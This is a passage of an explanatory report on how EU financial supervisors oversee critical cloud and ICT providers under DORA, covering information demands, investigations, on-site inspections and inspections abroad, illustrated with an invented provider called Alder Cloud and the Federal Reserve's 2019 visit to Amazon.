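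The authorities can also concentrate their effort, because only selected providers face an in-depth review or inspection in a given year. The average of 4.1 covers all kinds of examination at every provider. For in-depth reviews and inspections alone, the authorities had about 26 full-time equivalents in 2026. If they chose five providers, each would get about five people for a full year, or a larger team for a few months. Those staff could closely examine a few subjects, such as backups or the management of software changes, but could not check a whole cloud.

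Designating more providers would spread the teams more thinly. If the authorities added three AI developers to the list and hired no one, the average would fall from 4.1 to 3.5. The new providers would pay fees from their first year, but the authorities would still need permission to create posts and qualified people to fill them.

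## Demands for information and investigations of records

A team of four or five people cannot read everything a cloud company records about itself, so much of its work is asking for the right documents. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), the adopted text of DORA, gives a Lead Overseer three formal ways to obtain information without entering the provider's premises. It can send a simple request, which the provider may decline; demand the information by decision; or open a general investigation. The overseers also stay in regular contact with each provider.

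### Regular monitoring

Monitoring starts after designation, and the overseers need no incident or suspicion to justify it. The European Supervisory Authorities describe it as mostly desk work. The overseers meet managers and staff responsible for particular risks, and they collect periodic reports such as organisation charts, ICT budgets, security test results and audited accounts. They can then compare providers. For example, if one provider tested its backups once a year and similar companies tested theirs every month, the overseers could ask why.

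DORA does not prescribe a document for these contacts or list monitoring among the Lead Overseer's powers. Providers have a general duty to cooperate in good faith, but the Lead Overseer can impose periodic penalty payments (daily sums charged until a provider cooperates) only to enforce formal measures. If Alder kept postponing a meeting, the Lead Overseer would have to make a formal demand before it could threaten a penalty.

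### Simple requests and decisions

A simple request suits developments that the annual plan did not foresee, such as an outage or a newly discovered threat. The overseers can use the answer to decide whether to look further. In the request, they must cite Article 37 of DORA, state the purpose, specify the information they want and set a deadline. They must also tell the provider's representative that answering is voluntary, but that any answer must not be incorrect or misleading. The authorities expect a reply, but missing the deadline carries no financial penalty.

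When the Lead Overseer requests information by decision, the provider must supply it. Like a simple request, the decision states the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and the deadline. It also warns of periodic penalty payments if the answer is late or incomplete, and explains the provider's right to appeal to the supervisory authorities' Board of Appeal and to have the Court of Justice of the EU review the decision. The Lead Overseer sends a copy to the competent authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers.

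The Lead Overseer must consult the Oversight Forum before it uses any of its formal powers, even to make a simple request for information. During an outage, it may therefore get an answer sooner by asking through regular monitoring.

If a provider does not answer, the Lead Overseer must wait at least 30 days from the notification of its decision before imposing a penalty payment. Suppose Alder receives a decision on 1 March with a deadline of 15 March and sends nothing. The Lead Overseer cannot impose a payment before 31 March, and it must first let Alder comment on its findings.

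DORA deals less clearly with false answers. The provider is fully responsible for information that is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, but Article 37 sets no separate fine for lying. Suppose Alder understates the length of an outage in reply to a decision, and the overseers discover this a year later. They could treat the false answer as non-compliance and demand a correct one. But penalty payments are meant to compel compliance, so if Alder promptly corrected its answer, there might be nothing left to penalise. A false reply to a simple request is even harder to penalise, because the provider did not have to reply. The Lead Overseer's obvious next step would be to ask again by decision.

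### What the Lead Overseer can ask for

Article 37 covers all information necessary for the Lead Overseer's duties, including information about companies to which the provider has outsourced work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/295* (2025) gives 24 categories of information, without limiting the Lead Overseer to them. They include:

- contracts with financial customers and subcontractors
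- the group's structure and major shareholders, and minutes of board and committee meetings that concern services supporting financial entities
- policies for security, encryption, software changes, backups and recovery
- descriptions of major incidents that directly or indirectly affected financial entities in the EU
- audit reports, certificates and the results of resilience tests, including simulated attacks
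- the locations of data centres that serve financial entities, inside and outside the EU
- extracts from monitoring systems and from the systems that deliver the services
- financial statements, and budgets for ICT and security

Examiners can use extracts to check what actually happened against a provider's policies. Before the AWS outage of October 2025, a policy on software changes might have described how AWS meant to update its directory entries, while logs might have shown that one copy of the updating program was running far behind another. But to find this, an examiner would have had to know which of the company's many logs to request.

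The provider must use a separate template to describe each subcontractor's service, the sites that deliver it and the subcontractor's access to sensitive data. It must also give the dates of the subcontractor's recovery tests over the past three years and state whether the provider took part. This could reveal, for example, that a provider relies on a subcontractor's recovery plan but has not taken part in any recent test of it.

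The Lead Overseer sends its demand to the critical provider. Article 37 gives it no power to issue a decision to a subcontractor that is not designated as critical, even though the information it can demand includes extracts from subcontractors' monitoring systems. The provider has to obtain those extracts, which may be difficult if its contract with the subcontractor gives it no right to them.

Providers must follow the structure set out in the request and show where each piece of information appears in the documents they submit. This makes it harder to hide an answer in thousands of pages. They must also use a language customary in international finance, in practice usually English.

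### Which records would show data centre capacity

A data centre's capacity depends mainly on the number and type of its servers and on the electricity available to run them. None of the 24 categories mentions chips, megawatts or floor space, but some of the records could contain this information:

| Record | What it could show | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| List of data centres | Where the provider serves financial customers | The size of each site, and sites used only by other customers |
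| Extracts from server monitoring | How many machines are running and how busy they are | Machines outside the scope of the request |
| Contracts with data centre landlords | Space and power that the provider rents | Capacity in buildings that it owns |
| Recovery plans | Spare capacity reserved for a failure | Total capacity |
| Accounts and ICT budgets | Spending on equipment | What the provider installed at each site |
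| Security certificates and audit reports | Which sites and controls an auditor examined | The number of servers |

Server monitoring is the most direct of these sources. The provider would normally produce the extract itself, so the overseers would need other records, such as those of electricity use or equipment purchases, to check that it was complete. They would have to show that they needed those records too.

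The Lead Overseer has a good reason to ask about some kinds of capacity. DORA requires it to assess whether services to financial entities are available, continuous and scalable (able to grow with demand). If Alder's Frankfurt region failed, its banks might need to move to Dublin at once, and the Lead Overseer could reasonably ask whether Dublin had enough spare servers. The Lead Overseer would find it harder to justify demanding the number of AI chips in a building that played no part in serving financial customers.

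### General investigations

A general investigation is a formal review of one or more areas of risk. It is usually part of the provider's annual oversight plan, and it may examine a new concern or check whether the provider has corrected an old one. The team can spend more time on the subject than regular monitoring allows and can question the people involved.

The Lead Overseer prepares two documents for an investigation. The first is a decision that requires the provider to submit to the investigation. It states the subject and purpose, the possible periodic penalty payments, the available legal remedies and the right to a review by the Court of Justice. The second is a written authorisation that the investigators must produce when they use their powers. It repeats the subject, purpose and possible payments, and according to the European Supervisory Authorities it also names the investigators.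 In good time before the investigation starts, the Lead Overseer must tell the competent authorities of the provider's financial customers that it will take place and who will carry it out.

Article 38 gives the investigators five powers. Suppose a faulty software update stopped Alder's payment service for six hours, and Alder says it had tested the update beforehand.

The team could first examine the test results, the instructions for installing the update and the log of what engineers did. The power covers records, data, procedures and other relevant material in any medium, so the team could examine them whether Alder kept them in a database, a chat archive or a paper notebook.

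The team could also take certified copies or extracts, or require Alder to supply them. A certified copy is one formally confirmed as true to the original. If Alder later changed or lost the original, the team would still have evidence of what it contained. This matters for computer logs because many systems delete them automatically after a few weeks.

If the test log ended an hour before the update was ready, the team could summon Alder's representatives to explain why, orally or in writing, and record their answers. If they refused or answered incompletely, Alder could face periodic penalty payments.

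The team may interview other people, such as a former engineer, a subcontractor's employee or a technician at one of the banks, only if they consent. DORA does not define "representatives", so Alder and the Lead Overseer might disagree about whether the team could summon an ordinary engineer or would need the engineer's consent. This could limit the investigation, since the engineer who installed the update may know more about it than any manager.

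Finally, the team could ask for records of telephone and data traffic. These normally show when a connection took place, who or what it linked and how much data passed, but not what anyone said. They could help establish when Alder's engineers first called for help, or whether payments traffic moved to a backup site.

Article 38 does not expressly allow the team to run its own tests on the provider's systems. The investigators could read the results of Alder's last backup test and question the people who ran it. If Alder had never run one, they could mainly record that fact and propose a recommendation.

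The Lead Overseer can impose periodic penalty payments for incomplete records, as it can for incomplete answers. The rules are still weak on false answers, but lying is riskier in an investigation because the team can check what representatives say against logs, copied records and other witnesses' accounts. The investigators put their findings in a report, and the Lead Overseer has three months from the end of the investigation to adopt recommendations.

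### Four kinds of investigation

The European Supervisory Authorities give four examples of general investigations, which they can combine:

- A "regular" investigation gives the overseers a broad understanding of a provider's business, risks and most critical services.
- A thematic investigation looks at the same risk across several providers. It usually starts with questionnaires and data collection and may lead to on-site inspections.
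- A targeted investigation, or "deep dive", examines a specific risk at one provider through desk work and meetings.
- A follow-up investigation checks earlier work in more detail than regular monitoring does, such as progress on a recommendation in a high-risk area.

A small team can run a thematic investigation efficiently by sending every provider the same questions and then concentrating on unusual answers. But this approach relies heavily on what providers report about themselves. If all 19 said they tested their backups, the overseers would still need to check test records from at least some of them.

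### Who sees the information

Information about a provider's weaknesses could help an attacker, so Article 55 of DORA puts confidential information under professional secrecy. The duty binds everyone who works or has worked for a competent authority under DORA, including outside auditors and experts. Staff of the three supervisory authorities have a similar duty under the regulations that established those bodies. They may pass protected information to other people or authorities only where EU or national law provides for it.

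The Lead Overseer reports the outcome of information requests and investigations to the Joint Oversight Network. It also exchanges relevant information about the provider with competent authorities, which receive the recommendations as well. Banks learn only about the risks identified in the recommendations, and the recommendations are not public. If an investigation found that a provider had left a serious flaw in its login software unrepaired, a bank's supervisor could learn the details, while the bank might hear only that the provider's access controls posed a risk.

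Providers must send information through a secure electronic channel chosen by the Lead Overseer. The supervisory authorities and competent authorities may process personal data, such as the names of engineers in a log, only where their duties under DORA require it.

DORA's oversight rules contain no express exemption for legally privileged documents, such as a lawyer's advice on whether a provider is liable for an outage. Article 37 mentions lawyers only in allowing them to supply information on a client's behalf. General EU law may fill part of this gap. In competition investigations, the EU courts protect a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence, but not advice from its in-house lawyers. A provider could claim the same protection under DORA, but Article 38 sets out no procedure for handling disputed documents, such as keeping them sealed until a court has ruled.

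### The data of other customers

According to the European Supervisory Authorities, oversight does not cover issues with services that a provider sells to customers outside regulated finance. This should keep a hospital's or an AI developer's files out of an investigation. But the separation is harder to maintain in a cloud's technical records, because customers share the same systems. A storage service's log might show a request from a bank on one line and one from a hospital on the next.

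DORA does not explain how to separate them. If the provider removed the hospital's entries before handing over the log, the overseers would have to trust that it had removed nothing else. In a general investigation, the team could examine the full log and copy only the relevant extracts, but it would then see some of the hospital's activity. That may be acceptable when the entries show only times and volumes, but it would be more sensitive if they revealed a company's business plans, for example through a sudden increase in rented computing capacity.

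The contents of customers' files are less exposed than the records of their activity. AWS says that its lack of visibility into the data customers upload is a basic part of how its cloud works, so an extract from its systems would be more likely to show how much a customer stored than what the files contained.

### What providers objected to

The three supervisory authorities consulted the public on a draft of the information rules before the Commission adopted them in October 2024. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, accepted that the Lead Overseer could ask for necessary information but thought the list too broad. AWS concentrated more on what would happen to sensitive information after a provider had sent it. The adopted regulation met few of their requests:

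| Request | Made by | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| A right to redact or summarise any document to remove irrelevant information | DIGITALEUROPE | No such right |
| No disclosure that could breach other legal duties, such as confidentiality or stock exchange rules | DIGITALEUROPE | No such exception |
| Subcontracting information only for services that support critical or important functions | DIGITALEUROPE | Information on the whole chain behind services to financial entities |
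| A definition of "sensitive data" | DIGITALEUROPE | No definition |
| Only the general location of data centres, such as the city | DIGITALEUROPE | Their location and a list of all relevant premises |
| Secure channels for storing and handling information, as well as sending it | AWS | Secure channels for sending it |
| A classification system for highly sensitive security data | AWS | No such system |

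The European Commission did not explain these choices in the regulation's recitals, but some are easy to defend. If providers could redact whatever they considered irrelevant, the overseers could not check a redaction without seeing the original. Inspectors also need the exact location of data centres, because they cannot visit a building without an address, or judge whether two backup sites could flood together if they know only the city. DIGITALEUROPE warned that revealing these locations, even only to the Lead Overseer, would create a significant physical security risk.

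The concern about storage is harder to dismiss. A single collection of data centre addresses, vulnerability scans and attack test results from 19 major suppliers would be valuable to a hostile government or criminal group. About 120 people from many institutions use the shared workspace for DORA oversight, and a secure channel protects the information only during its original delivery. Professional secrecy rules forbid those people to disclose what they read, but do not prevent break-ins to their systems. The authorities have general duties to protect their data, but the information rules lack the specific safeguards AWS wanted.

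One change, however, favoured the industry. The draft would have required companies applying voluntarily for designation to describe their investment plans, which might have shown where they intended to build new data centres. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to limit this to plans relevant to the application. The final rules require information about future business strategy but do not mention investment plans.

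## How an on-site inspection works

An inspection is the most intrusive examination a Lead Overseer can carry out. *Article 39 Inspections* (European Union, 2022), the part of DORA that governs inspections, lets the Lead Overseer and the joint examination team enter a critical provider's premises. A general investigation relies mainly on records and explanations, but during an inspection the team can also look at the equipment and watch staff use it. According to the European Supervisory Authorities, the main goal is to better understand a provider's practices, processes, layout and equipment. Inspectors can also check whether the provider's earlier reports were reliable.

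### Powers under Article 39

Article 39 expressly gives the people whom the Lead Overseer authorises two powers:

- to enter any business premises, land or property of the provider, including head offices, operation centres and secondary premises
- to seal business premises, books or records, for as long as the inspection requires and only to the extent necessary

An inspection covers the full range of relevant ICT systems, networks, devices, information and data used for, or contributing to, the provider's services to financial entities. The Lead Overseer can also carry out an inspection off-site. Inspections outside the EU need the provider's consent and must meet other conditions.

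Article 39 does not repeat the powers that investigators have under Article 38 to take certified copies, summon representatives and record their answers. But the European Supervisory Authorities say that inspectors can request documents and gather information on site. If a provider disputed this, the Lead Overseer would probably have a stronger legal case if it had also opened a general investigation into the same subject.

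A seal is usually a sticker or tape that shows whether someone has opened a door or cabinet. It can protect a room of paper files overnight, but it is poorly suited to a working data centre. If inspectors sealed a server hall, engineers could not go in to replace a failed cooling pump, and the inspection might cause the kind of outage DORA is meant to prevent. Someone could also still delete files over the network. For computer records, a certified copy would usually protect the evidence better.

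The premises must belong to the provider in some sense, but Article 39 does not specify how this applies to rented buildings. If Alder Cloud, the invented company from earlier sections, rents a hall for its servers, the hall is probably part of its business premises, but the landlord's generators next door may not be. Equinix and InterXion, which rent out data centre space, are critical providers, so their Lead Overseer could inspect their generators directly. A landlord that is not a designated critical provider has no duty to submit to an inspection, so Alder would have to persuade it to let the inspection team in.

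### Which systems inspectors can examine

An inspection can cover only services for financial entities, but this includes anything that contributes to those services. A bank's virtual server, for example, depends on a physical machine, a network, login software, cooling and electricity. Inspectors can examine all of these, even if thousands of other customers also depend on them.

Suppose one hall in Alder's Frankfurt data centre holds servers that banks share with retailers, and another holds chips that Alder rents only to an AI developer. The team could inspect the first hall. It could also inspect the electrical equipment that feeds both halls, since a fault there could cut off the banks. But it would have little basis for examining the developer's use of the chips. Software that assigns work to machines in both halls would be a harder case. Alder might argue that only part of it was relevant,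 and Article 39 has no procedure for settling such a dispute during a visit.

National security could keep inspectors out of some areas. According to DORA's recitals, the law should not affect member states' responsibility for defence and national security, including decisions about supplying sensitive information. A government might rely on this to refuse inspectors access to a hall that Alder reserves for the country's defence ministry, even if the hall shares a power supply with banks' servers.

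### Planning the visit

The yearly risk assessment determines how often the overseers inspect each provider. They put the main inspections in the annual plan but can add others if they learn something worrying or a new risk appears.

Suppose the 2027 assessment identifies power failures as a serious risk at Alder. The company has told the overseers that its Frankfurt data centre has two independent electricity supplies, and that banks can move to its Dublin region within an hour if both fail. But incident reports from several banks describe a power failure that lasted much longer. The overseers add an inspection of the Frankfurt site to Alder's plan.

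The joint examination team first decides what to examine, when and how, given the staff it has. It gathers what it knows from monitoring and earlier examinations, selects the subjects and the type of on-site inspection, and looks for gaps that a visit could fill. For Alder, the team has electrical diagrams and a recovery plan, but no evidence that anyone has tested the move to Dublin with realistic traffic. It decides to concentrate on the power supply and recovery, and leaves out access controls, which a recent audit examined.

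A small team probably has to choose narrowly like this, because if it tried to inspect everything at one large data centre, it would have little time for each part.

After consulting the Joint Oversight Network and the Oversight Forum, the Lead Overseer prepares a decision and a written authorisation, as it would for a general investigation. Both state the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the decision also sets the start date.

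The wording of the subject affects what the inspectors can do. If the decision covers only the electricity supply in Frankfurt, they would struggle to justify examining how Alder tests its software. A broader subject such as "continuity of services to financial entities" would give them more freedom, but Alder could more easily argue that the decision was too vague.

Article 39 refers to "officials and other persons" whom the Lead Overseer authorises. These could include an outside electrical engineer, although the European Supervisory Authorities expect members of the joint examination team to carry out the visit.

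### Notice

The Lead Overseer must inform the competent authorities of Alder's financial customers in good time before the inspection starts. It must also give Alder reasonable notice of a planned visit, though DORA does not set a number of days. Alder might need time to arrange security passes, safety training for high-voltage areas and meetings with the right engineers.

The Lead Overseer can inspect without notifying the provider in two cases. The first is when an emergency or crisis makes notice impossible, for example after a fire that has stopped payments at several banks. The second is when notice would make the inspection ineffective, as it might if the team suspected that Alder would delete test logs or borrow spare equipment for the day of the visit. Article 39 does not require a court to approve an unannounced inspection in advance, but Alder could ask the Court of Justice to review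 the decision afterwards.

Even so, complete surprise would be hard to achieve. A provider learns of its main planned inspections when it receives its annual plan. The exceptions to notice apply only to the provider, so the Lead Overseer must still inform the competent authorities, and there could be dozens of them for a company with financial customers across the EU. Their staff must keep the information secret, but a leak becomes more likely as more people know.

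An unannounced inspection in a competition case works differently. Under Regulation 1/2003, European Commission officials who suspect a cartel can arrive without warning, examine and copy business records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. Staff from the national competition authority can help them, and with a national court's authorisation they can also search private homes. If the company resists, the member state must give the officials the help they need, including police where appropriate, after obtaining a court's approval if national law requires it. A company that breaks a seal can face a fine of up to 1% of its total turnover; in 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON Energie €38 million for doing so. DORA's inspectors can also enter premises and apply seals, but Article 39 provides for neither police assistance nor a fine for a broken seal. If Alder's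 guards kept the gate closed, the inspectors could not force their way in, and the Lead Overseer would have to rely on periodic penalty payments and pressure through Alder's financial customers.

### Collecting evidence

On the start date, the inspectors show their authorisation and divide the subjects among themselves. They do some of their work in meeting rooms. The European Supervisory Authorities expect each provider's main EU contact company to have enough office space for an inspection and staff with the knowledge and authority to deal with the overseers.

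At Alder, one inspector follows the cables from the two electricity supplies through the building. The diagrams show them as separate lines, but in the basement they run through the same duct for 20 metres, so one fire or flood could cut both. Another inspector compares maintenance records with the dates on the generators and asks the engineers on duty what they would do if the power failed.

The team also wants to see whether Alder can move a service to Dublin. Article 39 does not expressly let inspectors operate the provider's systems or run their own tests, so they ask Alder's engineers to demonstrate the move with a test service. The move takes four hours, not the one hour stated in the recovery plan, because Dublin has too few spare servers.

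Inspectors need to support each finding with evidence that others can check later, such as a photograph of the duct or the system log from the test. They would normally work in English, but the authorities also follow the EU's 1958 language rules, which could entitle a German subsidiary of Alder to receive formal documents in German.

### From the report to the recommendations

After the visit, the team writes a report of the facts and its preliminary findings, and may need to collect more data to do so. The team then sends the report to Alder, which checks the facts. Alder might, for example, produce evidence of a third cable that the inspectors missed because it enters on the other side of the building. Alder can correct mistakes but has no right to veto the team's conclusions.

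The authorities then assess the quality of the report, and the team drafts preliminary recommendations. At a closing meeting, the team and Alder discuss the recommendations, the most important findings and possible deadlines for repairs. Alder may explain that it can reroute one cable within weeks but needs a year to add enough servers in Dublin.

The Lead Overseer has three months from the end of the inspection to adopt its recommendations, as it does after a general investigation. It must first give Alder 30 calendar days to comment on how the draft would affect customers outside finance. If the inspection ended on 21 May, the deadline would be 21 August, and the draft would have to reach Alder by about 20 July. This leaves about two months for the report, the factual check, the quality assessment and the closing meeting.

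The guide does not define exactly when an inspection is complete. If the Lead Overseer counts the report deadline from the closing meeting instead of the last day on site, the team has more time to write, but Alder's banks may remain exposed to the fault for longer.

### What a visit can show

Documents describe how a data centre should work, or how it worked when someone last tested it. A visit can show whether the building and its staff match the description:

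| Subject | What documents may say | What inspectors could find on site |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The site has two independent supplies | Both cables run through one duct |
| Generators | They can run for 48 hours | The fuel tanks are half empty |
| Physical security | Only approved staff can enter the server hall | A door does not lock, or guards let people follow one another in |
| Equipment | The inventory lists every server and network device | Some devices are missing from the racks or from the list |
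| Recovery | Engineers can restore a service within an hour | Only one person on the shift knows how |

Inspectors can make these observations without knowing more about cloud computing than the provider does. An electrical engineer, for example, can recognise a shared duct without understanding the software on the servers. Site visits may therefore suit a small team better than trying to review millions of lines of code.

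The main weakness of on-site inspections is that they show one site on particular days. A provider that knows the date can fill its fuel tanks and put its best engineers on the shift. A hyperscale provider may also have dozens of data centres, and a good result in Frankfurt is weak evidence about a data centre in Milan. The team could reduce this problem by announcing a period of several weeks and choosing the exact site and day later, provided the decision still fixed the inspection's start date.

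### What encryption and shared machines hide

Inspectors in a shared data centre usually cannot identify whose data a particular cabinet contains, unless a customer has rented dedicated equipment. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical server into several virtual machines and prevents them from reading one another's memory. A bank's virtual machine may run beside a retailer's and restart on different hardware the next day. Storage software also divides files into pieces and spreads them across many disks.

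Encryption can also prevent inspectors from reading the data a provider stores. Cloud providers commonly encrypt data both in transit between machines and on disk, so an inspector who removed a disk could not read it. Software normally has to decrypt data in a server's memory before using it, but some processors can keep memory encrypted so that even the provider's administrators cannot read it. If only the bank holds the key to its files, the provider cannot decrypt them for the inspectors.

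Alder still has records of how customers use its machines. To run the service and send bills, it must know which account is using which virtual machine, for how long, and how much storage the account uses. Inspectors could use these records to work out how many banks would lose service if the Frankfurt hall failed, or to check whether the banks' traffic moved to Dublin during an outage.

These records would not show whether a bank could use the data it recovered. An encrypted backup might be complete and arrive on time but contain corrupted account balances, which the bank would discover only by opening it. Inspectors also could not tell from the server hall whether customers' systems were properly separated. To check, they would have to examine the hypervisor's settings and the results of tests in which specialists tried to get from one virtual machine into another.

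### Inspections since the first designations

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an on-site inspection under Article 39. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions no inspections but describes the preparations. By the end of 2025, the authorities had begun formal contact with the 19 providers, drafted oversight plans for 2026 and gradually set up the joint examination teams. They had also appointed the EBA as Lead Overseer for all 19, so for now the EBA would make every inspection decision.

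The Joint Committee of the European Supervisory Authorities planned the first examinations for 2026, but its programme does not show that any of them involved an on-site inspection.

PwC Legal (2026), a law firm, wrote in July that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any critical provider. This is weak evidence that no inspections have taken place, because the Lead Overseer has no reason to penalise a provider that cooperates.

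The European Banking Authority's conference *The first two years of DORA Oversight*, held in Paris on 2 December 2026, might have been an occasion to announce inspection results. Officials from all three authorities attended. Business Quarter's article on the event listed inspections among the Lead Overseer's powers but did not report that one had taken place. The article was short and mainly about AI developers, so it could have left out an official's remarks about inspections.

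All of this is hard to interpret because the authorities do not publish their recommendations, and Article 39 does not require them to announce an inspection or publish its report. The Joint Committee plans to report yearly on the Oversight Forum's activities and could include the number of inspections carried out in 2026. There may also be more to report in later years, since ESMA plans to expand its direct supervision significantly, including its work on critical technology providers under DORA, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA announces increased action in 2027-2029*.

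### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

An earlier example comes from the United States, where the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank supervisors examine services that a bank has outsourced as though the bank were performing them on its own premises. In April 2019, examiners from the Richmond branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. They were mainly interested in the resilience of Amazon's cloud and its backup systems, according to The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia*. The trade publication Risk.net, in *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, called this the first formal examination of a cloud provider.

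An Amazon employee escorted the examiners during the visit, and they could read certain documents on company laptops but could not take anything away, PYMNTS reported. When federal officials later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how they would store and use the information, who would have access and for how long, according to Banking Dive.

The American law gives supervisors broad formal authority, so these restrictions seem to reflect what Amazon would accept more than a clear limit in the law. They would have made the examination less useful, because examiners who cannot keep a copy may be unable to prove later what a document said, compare it with another provider's records or show it to a specialist who was not there. DORA is more explicit, since a Lead Overseer that opens a general investigation can require certified copies. However, AWS later raised concerns about DORA's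 information rules that were similar to Amazon's earlier concerns about storage.

Most of what is publicly known about the visit comes from one *Wall Street Journal* report, based partly on unnamed people familiar with it. Other outlets repeated that report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also differed on the location. Business Insider said it was a data centre in Richmond, Risk.net said it was the company's offices, and others mentioned only a facility in Virginia. Business Insider may have named the examiners' home city by mistake. If the examiners saw only offices, the visit shows little about how Amazon would have treated them in a server hall.

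Around the same time, a former Amazon employee broke into data that the bank Capital One stored in Amazon's cloud. The examiners who visited Amazon also supervised Capital One and apparently did not know about the breach, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*.

The breach is not good evidence that the examination was careless, because the intruder got in through a misconfigured firewall that Capital One managed, while the examiners were looking at Amazon's resilience and backups. Capital One did not discover it until July. Technology companies often argue that cloud customers must secure what they run on the service, and the faulty setting here was the customer's. An inspection under DORA could miss a similar mistake, because Article 39 covers the provider's systems. The bank's own supervisor would have to check how the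 bank had configured them.

Audioboom's *Why the Federal Reserve Is Investigating Amazon* (2019), a podcast summary, said that the Federal Reserve was expected to make several more visits after the one in 2019. Risk.net later reported that the Federal Reserve was hiring more staff to examine Amazon, Google and Microsoft on site.

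## Premises outside the European Union

At least ten of the 19 critical providers belong to groups run from the United States, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Others are based in Britain, India or Japan. The providers' European data centres may depend on software that engineers on another continent write, update and control. During the AWS failure of October 2025, some Redshift users in every region could not run queries because Redshift checked their credentials in Virginia. Inspectors in Frankfurt might have discovered that dependence, but they could not have examined the equipment in Virginia.

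DORA lets critical providers serve EU customers from anywhere in the world and does not require them to keep banks' data, or the systems that serve banks, inside the EU. A foreign provider must, however, have a subsidiary in the EU that answers to the Lead Overseer. The Lead Overseer can inspect premises abroad only under strict conditions.

### The EU subsidiary

Article 31(12) of DORA gives a critical provider from outside the EU 12 months from its designation to establish an EU subsidiary. If the provider misses the deadline, financial entities in the EU must stop using its services. The legislators wanted the authorities to be able to enforce penalties against a company in the EU and quickly send it draft decisions for comment. They saw no alternative because other countries had no comparable oversight with which the EU could cooperate.

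For providers on the first list, the 12-month period ended around 18 November 2026. The deadline was probably easy to meet, since large suppliers to European banks usually have EU subsidiaries already. The provider must also tell the Lead Overseer about changes to the subsidiary's management structure.

DORA does not specify how many staff the subsidiary needs or what they must be able to do. A company with one director and a postal address might satisfy the wording of Article 31(12), but it would be of little use to an overseer. The European Supervisory Authorities therefore set out what they expect in their July 2025 guide. In proportion to the provider's size and complexity, the subsidiary should have:

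- enough information about the services that the provider sells to EU financial entities
- the authority and technical means to obtain the records that a Lead Overseer can demand, and to make the right staff available
- the accounts needed to calculate the oversight fee
- the money to pay that fee, and access to the group's money for any penalty
- managers who can make commitments on the provider's behalf

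The guide has no legal force, but critical providers have a binding duty to cooperate in good faith. Suppose Alder Cloud, the invented company from earlier sections, has its headquarters in Virginia and its main EU subsidiary in Dublin. The Lead Overseer asks the subsidiary for the log of software updates that engineers in Virginia released last month. Staff in Dublin should be able to get the log and find someone who can explain it. If headquarters could ignore the staff's request, the subsidiary would not meet the authorities' expectations.

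In their 2026 *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination*, the European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial authorities took the view that a request to the subsidiary can cover any information about services to EU financial entities, wherever the provider stores it. The Lead Overseer can therefore demand a log held in Virginia without sending anyone there.

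### The conditions for an inspection abroad

Some questions require a visit. Article 36 allows one if it meets five conditions:

1. **The Lead Overseer cannot achieve its aim inside the EU.** Neither dealing with the subsidiary nor examining premises in the EU would be enough.
2. **The inspection is necessary.** The Lead Overseer must consider that it could not fully and effectively do its job without the visit.
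3. **The inspection relates directly to ICT services for EU financial entities.** A site that serves only American hospitals would not qualify.
4. **The provider consents.**
5. **The relevant foreign authority does not object.** The Lead Overseer must notify it officially before the visit.

The Lead Overseer decides whether an inspection outside the EU is necessary, but either the provider or the foreign authority can stop it. Under international law, officials generally cannot exercise public powers in another country without that country's permission. An EU agency also has no means of forcing entry to premises outside the EU.

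Article 36 is clearer than Article 39 about rented buildings. It covers premises that the provider owns or uses "in any way" to serve EU financial entities, so a server hall that Alder rents from another company would be covered. Its conditions apply outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to Pinsent Masons' *DORA and UK inspection powers differ, EU-UK agreement highlights*.

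Even with everyone's agreement, the Lead Overseer has fewer powers abroad:

| Power | In the EU | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | Yes | Yes |
| Examine records and take certified copies | Yes | Yes |
| Interview people who agree to it | Yes | Yes |
| Summon the provider's representatives to explain | Yes | No |
| Request records of telephone and data traffic | Yes | No |
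| Seal premises or records | Yes | No |

Inspectors in Virginia could copy a maintenance log but could not require the engineer who wrote it to explain an entry. They could ask Alder's subsidiary in Dublin instead, although the answer might be second-hand. They could not make a surprise visit because Alder would have to agree to the inspection first.

### An office in Ireland

Suppose Alder's Dublin office manages access to the systems that serve European banks. The Lead Overseer wants to know who can give an engineer administrator rights, which would let the engineer change or switch off those systems.

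Ireland is in the EU, so Article 39 applies in full and Alder must submit to the inspection, even though its parent company is American.

The team finds that staff in Dublin approve access requests during the day and staff in Virginia approve them at night. The Lead Overseer then orders the Irish subsidiary to supply six months of logs and a list of everyone in Virginia who can approve requests. The logs contain several approvals from the account of a manager who had left Alder two months earlier, so the overseers have found a serious weakness in Virginia without travelling there.

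### A data centre in Virginia

The logs also show that the access system for every Alder region runs in one Virginia data centre. Alder says that a second site in Ohio would take over if the Virginia site failed. The Lead Overseer has read the recovery plan but wants to inspect the equipment in Virginia and watch Alder's engineers switch the system to Ohio.

The Lead Overseer must first explain why it cannot settle the matter from the EU. Alder might offer a recent report by an independent auditor who watched the same test. If the report was thorough, the Lead Overseer would have trouble showing that a visit was necessary. It would have a better case if the auditor had only read the plan, or if the logs from Ohio did not match the report.

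It is easy to show that the access system is directly connected to EU finance, because European banks' services depend on it. A neighbouring hall that only an American AI developer uses would not qualify.

Alder must then consent. DORA sets no deadline for its answer and does not require it to give reasons. Alder could also consent on conditions, such as that an employee escorts the inspectors and that they take no copies. Amazon reportedly placed similar limits on the Federal Reserve's examiners in 2019. Article 36 lets inspectors take copies abroad, but if they insisted on doing so, Alder might refuse the visit. The Lead Overseer would have to decide whether a restricted visit was still worth making.

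The last condition leaves unclear whom to notify, because DORA does not define the "relevant authority". The Federal Reserve is a plausible choice, since it can examine services that American banks outsource. But if the Virginia site served European banks and no American ones, the Federal Reserve might say that the site was outside its responsibilities. DORA also does not say how long the Lead Overseer must wait before it can treat silence as no objection.

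### What remains after a refusal

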